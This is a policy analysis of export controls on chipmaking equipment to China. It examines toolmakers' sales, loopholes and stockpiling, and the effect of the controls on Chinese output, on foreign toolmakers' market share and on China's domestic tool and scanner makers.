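Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of the companies' total revenue, according to sales data that the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained from the companies (*New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry*, 2025). China's share of revenue ranged from 36% at ASML and Applied Materials to 44% at Tokyo Electron. These sums include tools for older chips, which China may buy freely, so they do not by themselves show that anyone evaded the controls. The committee did not accuse any toolmaker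 of breaking the law.

The companies cooperated with the committee. According to Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025), Mark Dougherty, who heads Tokyo Electron's US business, responded that the industry's sales to China had begun to fall in 2025, partly because of new rules. He also welcomed closer coordination between Washington and Tokyo.

Some of the purchases were stockpiling. Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese firms time to order years' worth of equipment. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, bought several years' supply in 2024 because it expected the United States to restrict it.

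Other firms bought tools just below the limits. In late 2023 the Dutch government stopped ASML from exporting its three best immersion scanners to China. Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, dropped to zero, but orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. ASML needed a licence for that model only when selling to certain advanced fabs, even though the scanner can also make 7 nm chips. China's share of the immersion scanners ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

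When Washington restricted some companies, related ones could buy equipment in their place. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, three chipmakers with links to Huawei, were among the top Chinese customers of all five toolmakers before the United States restricted them in December 2024. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam Research's sales to companies already on US lists fell by about $900 million. Its sales to companies that Washington would restrict by February 2025 rose by about $2 billion, net of that fall. The committee suspects that the new customers replaced the old ones. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network of fabs spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier.

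American rules also left foreign toolmakers free to sell to many companies on US lists. In 2024 the three US firms sold $786 million of equipment to companies then on a US list, while Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. Washington also approved many sales. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, under a policy that presumed denial only for tools uniquely needed at 10 nm and below. The committee thought the approved tools were very probably for less advanced chips.

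China also still gets parts and repairs for its chipmaking equipment. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing, and it applied for US licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own Chinese repair subsidiaries. BIS had approved none of the applications when the committee checked, but most of ASML's shipments from the Netherlands need no American licence. Ball (2025) testified to a House subcommittee, in *Export Control Loopholes*, that US and allied firms may still sell China some components of EUV scanners. Such parts help Chinese engineers build machines as well as maintain them.

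### Was Khan right about diversion?

In 2021 Khan wrote that the risk of a Chinese fab diverting tools other than scanners to a more advanced fab "would be low". There was no precedent for it in China. Chipmaking machines fill rooms and are easy to damage, and the manufacturer usually helps install them. Khan wanted governments to deny advanced scanners to the whole country.

Ball told Congress that Chinese firms stockpile older immersion scanners or divert them to advanced production lines, but cited no specific case. Patel and colleagues refer more cautiously to the "possible diversion" of over $30 billion of imported equipment. Defense One's *China's chip chokepoints* describes a criminal case in which two buyers allegedly hid the Chinese destination of an American machine for cutting up chips. Because that case concerns the smuggling of a fairly small tool, it is weak evidence on whether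 fabs move scanners between production lines.

Khan may therefore have been right that machines are hard to move, but that difficulty offered less protection than he suggested. A fab can buy a scanner for 28 nm chips and later use it for 7 nm ones without moving it, and an unlisted company can have new machines installed where it wants them. Khan proposed either refusing licences to any firm that owned an advanced fab or requiring inspections. Governments did not apply the first safeguard consistently, since ASML could still supply the NXT:1980i to some SMIC sites. Inspections are difficult because, as IAPS notes, US officials need permission from the Chinese authorities.

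### How much of the shortfall is due to equipment controls?

Low output does not by itself show that the equipment controls work. The main limit in 2026 seems to be high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and part of that shortage comes from a separate American ban on HBM exports announced in December 2024. Patel and colleagues reported that Samsung sent Chinese buyers seven million stacks of HBM in the month between the ban's announcement and its enforcement. They estimated that with unlimited HBM, China could make over five million 910C chips in 2026 instead of about 300,000. If so, a shortage of tools for making processors did not hold output down this year.

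Equipment still matters to the memory shortage, because CXMT needs more machines to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Patel and colleagues think well-targeted controls could slow that conversion considerably. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced processors, HBM and packaging as severely constrained, so if one shortage eased, another might soon limit output.

Huawei's sales, by contrast, overstate how well SMIC was doing in 2024 and 2025. Huawei kept production going in those years with more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that it obtained from TSMC in violation of US controls. As those dies run out, a rise in SMIC's production may only replace them.

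Fabs also improve with practice regardless of export rules, and China was behind before the controls began. In 2021, Khan estimated that China's most advanced production, at 14 nm, was six years behind the leaders. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* puts the gap in processor manufacturing at three to five years. DW compares China's 7 nm chips with those TSMC released in 2018, which suggests a gap closer to eight years. The controls may have prevented China from catching up faster, but these estimates cannot show by how much.

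The effect of lithography controls should become easier to see as China's memory supply improves. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide Huawei, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from about three-fold to nine-fold. Nvidia's access to denser manufacturing processes is one reason for that growth.

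### Effective controls or a costly delay?

ASML's sales support IAPS's view that controls work best when they keep a tool out of China entirely, as with EUV. The countrywide Dutch ban ended orders for two advanced scanners, while the older model, which only some fabs were barred from buying, sold better than ever. The House committee also found that China's capacity to make advanced processors had grown little since 2020, while its share of older chips kept rising. Older chips are easier to make, so the controls do not explain all of that difference. Patel and colleagues, however, expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

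Others think the controls are delaying China but have a growing downside. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* accepts that they limit China's access to frontier technology in the short term, but argues that they have made its push for self-sufficiency more urgent and unified. SMIC has plenty of customers to help pay for this push. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that the company ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. China has also begun making a few of its own immersion scanners.

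Chinese firms are also looking for methods that need fewer restricted tools. Huawei plans to stack processor dies, and hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm chip with 5 nm-class manufacturing by 2031. Most of the machines that align and bond the dies fall outside the export controls. At Besi, a leading maker of these machines, China's share of revenue rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. If stacking works, governments will have to control more types of tool to get the same effect. But stacking is much harder with large, hot AI processors than with phone chips, and Huawei does not plan to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030.

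So far there is more evidence that complete controls work than that the delay will be temporary, which is still mostly a forecast. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030. That would be at least 13 times its output this year, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

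## Are the controls costing US, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers their market share?

Toolmakers and some analysts fear that the controls are handing China, the world's largest equipment market, to Chinese competitors. CSET expected the losses to be temporary. Khan reasoned that world demand for chips does not depend on where the fabs are, so if China cannot build a fab, chipmakers elsewhere will eventually build the same capacity and buy the same machines. In January 2020, after the Dutch government blocked an EUV sale to China, ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, likewise said that the company would ship to a different customer in a different country.

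### Khan's estimate of the losses

In 2021 Khan estimated what toolmakers would lose before sales recovered if they stopped supplying every fab in China:

1. An industry forecast put spending on fab equipment in China at $13.2 billion for 2021.
2. American, Japanese and Dutch firms had 94% of the market, so they would lose about $12.5 billion of sales a year.
3. Their gross margin, which is revenue minus the direct cost of making the goods, averaged 45%. That makes the loss about $5.6 billion a year.
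4. Sales would stay depressed for two years, for a total of about $11.2 billion.

Khan counted only the gross margin because a firm that doesn't build a machine also saves the cost of building it. The margin pays for research, overheads and profit, and Khan suggested that governments make up the loss with research funding. A narrower control would cost less. Fabs at 16 nm and below accounted for 8.2% of the projected spending, so cutting off only those would cost about $920 million. Cutting off fabs at 28 nm and below would cost $6.3 billion.

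Khan based the two years on the time it takes to build a leading-edge fab, about three years. Khan then subtracted six months because toolmakers start shipping before a fab is finished, three months because they would have notice of the controls, and three months because customers already wait for their orders.

China's market has since grown well beyond the 2021 forecast. The five largest toolmakers sold $38 billion to China in 2024. If they lost all of those sales, they would lose about $34 billion at the same margin and over the same two years. Khan accepted that Chinese subsidies lead to extra purchases, so the toolmakers would never recover some of those sales.

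The estimate depends most on the assumption that a Chinese fab won't be built if it can't get foreign tools. If the fab opens with Chinese tools instead, it makes the chips that a fab elsewhere would have made, and foreign toolmakers lose the sale for good. Khan's argument is therefore strong for advanced scanners but weak for tools that Chinese firms can already supply.

### Sales since 2022

The five largest toolmakers' sales to China grew by two-thirds from 2022 to 2024 instead of slumping. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen reports that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024.

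This is a poor test of Khan's forecast, because the three governments never banned all tool sales to China. Chinese firms could still buy tools for older chips, and they stockpiled them. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably buy less while they absorbed the tools they already had. China's share of ASML's revenue then fell from 36% in 2024 to 29.4% in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026). Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together still earned nearly $19 billion in revenue from China in their 2025 financial years, over 30% of revenue at each firm (Index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*).

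Allen concludes that the controls changed what China buys more than total demand. China bought more tools for older chips, and the advanced tools it could not buy went instead to fabs in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. ASML's finance chief told investors in 2024 that the company bases its sales forecasts on world demand for wafers and has no separate figure for China. Conditions in 2026 favour Khan's argument, because tools are scarce worldwide and a firm that cannot sell to China can probably find another buyer. However, a boom is weak evidence of what would happen in a downturn.

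### Are Chinese fabs designing out American tools?

In November 2024, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published both Allen's paper and a more pessimistic one, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich. They argue that Chinese fabs are "designing out" American tools, including ones that US firms are still allowed to sell them. An investor in the memory maker YMTC told the *Financial Times* that the company uses Chinese equipment if it works, then looks for suppliers outside the United States, and otherwise develops the tool with a supplier. Reinsch and colleagues worry that American firms will lose the revenue that pays for their research, and with it their technical lead.

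Their figures for Chinese suppliers look high. They report that China made 40% of its own equipment in 2023, up from 21% a year earlier, and that local firms won 47% of Chinese foundries' equipment tenders in the first eight months of 2023. Allen puts Chinese suppliers' share of equipment sales in China that year at 9.6% and cites another estimate of 15%. The 40% figure is also higher than more recent estimates for 2025, so it probably measures something other than share of spending.

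There is better evidence that buyers are turning to other foreign suppliers. ASML and Tokyo Electron each sold more to companies on US lists in 2024 than the three American firms combined. Reinsch and colleagues also cite a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study. It found that affected American suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% after new controls, while non-American firms that sold to the restricted Chinese companies did better.

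Worldwide market shares show no general shift from American to Japanese firms, though. CSET found that between 2019 and 2024 the American share of deposition tools held roughly steady at about 61%, while Japan lost about as much as China gained. In dry etching, American firms lost four percentage points, but every other country except China lost share too. These figures combine sales in all countries, so Japanese firms may have gained share in China while losing it elsewhere.

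Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the paper by Reinsch and colleagues, while the RAND Corporation funded Allen's. Reinsch and colleagues rely partly on interviews with toolmakers, and acknowledge that public data are too scarce to measure the shift to other foreign suppliers. But supporters of tighter controls also complain that American firms are losing market share. McGuire (2025) told Congress that weaker Dutch and Japanese rules contribute to this shift, and wanted the allies to match US controls. Reinsch and colleagues also prefer joint controls, but think Washington will have to relax some of its own rules to get them.

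### Production moves abroad

American toolmakers can also respond to controls by making their machines in other countries. In *Preserving the Chokepoints*, written before the October 2022 rule, CSET warned that this would remove an important source of leverage over China. Applied Materials already did half its manufacturing in Singapore. CSET found that many of the reasons for such moves predated the controls, including foreign acquisitions, access to engineers and the wish to be near customers in East Asia.

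The gap between what American firms sell to China and what they ship there from the United States has since widened. Allen estimates that the three largest firms' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times US equipment exports to China in 2016, 1.6 times in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told Allen that firms originally did much of this shipping from other countries to legally avoid controls that applied only to exports from the United States. In 2025 Chinese customs recorded $2 billion of equipment arriving directly from the United States, down by more than a third in a year (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*). Malaysia and Singapore have become larger sources.

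An American firm keeps its market share when it moves a factory abroad, but the US government may lose some control over the machines. A tool made in Malaysia comes under US export rules only if it meets one of the tests for foreign-made goods. Washington can broaden those tests, as the MATCH Act would, but CSET warned that this gives foreign firms a long-term reason to avoid American technology. Reinsch and colleagues heard of a Japanese toolmaker that was already removing American parts and advertising its machines as outside US jurisdiction.

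### How much Chinese toolmakers have gained

CSET updated its market-share figures in September 2026. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) found that Chinese firms had gained share in most of the main fab tools but remained almost absent from lithography. China's largest gain of the year was in ion implanters, where it had been losing share.

| Tool type | Change in China's world share, 2019–2024 | China's world share in 2025 | What Khan listed as a chokepoint |
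|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer flattening | Up 8 points | 12.6% | All such tools |
| Etching and cleaning | Up 6 points | 10.2% | Atomic layer etching |
| Deposition | Up 6 points | 9.8% (up 2.4 points in a year) | Advanced chemical vapour deposition |
| Ion implanters | Down | Up 2.8 points in a year | Advanced models |
| Lithography | Almost none | 0.2% | Mainly EUV and immersion scanners |

Chinese firms lost some market share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tools in 2025. They had been gaining in test tools, and in 2024 they held 69% of the world market for machines that test simple chips.

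Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, so their share of the Chinese market is much higher. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) gives two estimates for 2025, both from the research firm JW Insights. Chinese tools made up about 23% of what Chinese firms spent on new equipment, but 35% of the machines installed in Chinese fabs. Price explains much of the gap, because Chinese firms mostly supply cheaper machines while fabs still import the most expensive ones. If both figures covered the same machines, the average Chinese machine would cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one.

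The 35% figure may cover only recent installations, rather than every machine in the country. It rose from 25% in a single year, which is very fast for a share of all machines. If fabs added a fifth to their stock of machines in 2025 and scrapped none, about 85% of the new machines would have had to be Chinese to produce that rise.

The share of spending is the better guide to what foreign toolmakers have lost. China buys a little over a third of the world's equipment, so Chinese toolmakers' 23% share of that market is about 8% of the world market. Khan and Flynn put their world share at 2% in 2020, and Allen put it at 3.2% in 2023. These estimates use different data, but they suggest that Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly and that foreign firms still have over 90% of the world market.

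Chinese toolmakers' profits have not kept up with their sales. Nine of the country's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not rise (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Competition is one reason. An industry official told Yicai Global that some types of tool have more than 20 Chinese developers, which make similar products and fight price wars (*China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*). The largest firms have begun buying smaller ones. Thin margins leave less money for research, although state funding can make up some of the difference.

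### Chinese scanners

China began making immersion scanners in 2026 and plans to make about five that year and 20 in 2027, compared with about 130 a year from ASML (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Reuters named the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023. When the news came out in July, ASML's market value fell by roughly $44 billion.

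The new machines can probably process fewer wafers than the same number of ASML's. In 2021 Khan expected an immersion scanner from SMEE, the established Chinese maker, to process less than a third as many wafers as the leading models. If the new machines are that slow, 20 of them would do the work of about seven from ASML.

China's EUV machine is a prototype that has not yet made any chips. Khan forecast that a commercial version would take at least a decade, until 2031 or later, and nothing so far contradicts that. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes another Chinese machine, Xizhi, which uses an electron beam and so is too slow for mass production.

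ASML argues that a wider ban would speed up Chinese development. The company has a large financial interest in avoiding one, but the mechanism is plausible. A fab that can buy an older ASML scanner has little reason to accept a slower Chinese one, and toolmakers improve their machines by working with the fabs that use them. The MATCH Act's ban on all immersion scanners would send those fabs to Chinese suppliers. But China started producing scanners without such a ban, and at 20 machines a year it could not soon replace what ASML sells. A ban would probably slow the growth of China's advanced capacity first and help its scanner makers later.

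### Did the controls cause the gains?

Beijing was trying to replace foreign equipment long before the 2022 export controls. A 2015 government roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply half of the country's equipment for 90–32 nm chips by 2020 and 30% for 20–14 nm chips by 2025. It also called for Chinese immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030. NAURA, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Allen found that research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew quickly before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar-cell manufacturing equipment, which the United States did not control.

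However, some of the growth before 2022 was probably a response to controls that Chinese firms expected. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American chips, and Chinese leaders took this as a warning. The following year YMTC had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working full-time to remove American technology from its supply chain, although no significant US controls applied to it at that point.

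The timing of some gains also suggests that the 2022 rule mattered. China's share of the market for wafer-flattening tools rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. The Chinese toolmaker Piotech gained nearly all of its share of the market for chemical vapour deposition tools between 2022 and 2024. Chinese industry insiders told Yicai Global that the restrictions had sped up the growth of Chinese toolmakers.

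Other pressures also push Chinese chipmakers toward local tools. Chinese officials unofficially require them to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from local firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. The worldwide shortage of tools in 2026, which is unrelated to export rules, gives them another reason to buy locally.

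Chinese toolmakers have gained most where machines are easier to build and least in lithography, where foreign controls are among the strictest, which suggests that technical difficulty is the main limit on their gains. The controls probably made Chinese fabs more willing to try local tools, but the available data are not enough to separate that effect from the effect of Beijing's own policy. Both CSIS papers predict that China will keep replacing American equipment even if Washington relaxes its rules.

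### Which gains weaken a chokepoint?

A Chinese gain weakens a chokepoint only if the new tool can replace one that the supplier countries could otherwise withhold. Many of the gains do not meet this condition. Physical vapour deposition tools, ordinary etchers and machines for testing simple chips were not on Khan's list, so Chinese success with these tools reduces foreign firms' sales without removing a chokepoint.

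Wafer flattening is the clearest case of a weakened chokepoint. Khan listed it as a chokepoint in 2021, and the Chinese firm Hwatsing now supplies flattening tools to SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. Ion implanters and chemical vapour deposition are harder to judge, because only the advanced versions are chokepoints and market shares do not show how advanced the Chinese machines are. Chinese firms had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, the most precise kind of deposition, in 2024. They supplied only about 12% of China's market for inspection and measurement tools in 2025, according to Yole Group.

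YMTC wants 70% of its tools to be Chinese, but it still needs foreign tools to make its advanced memory (Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*). The supplier countries could therefore still delay its expansion.

The smaller gains still matter for Khan's argument that China would struggle to replace every chokepoint tool at once, because each type of tool that Chinese firms master lets Beijing put more money and engineers into the rest, especially lithography.
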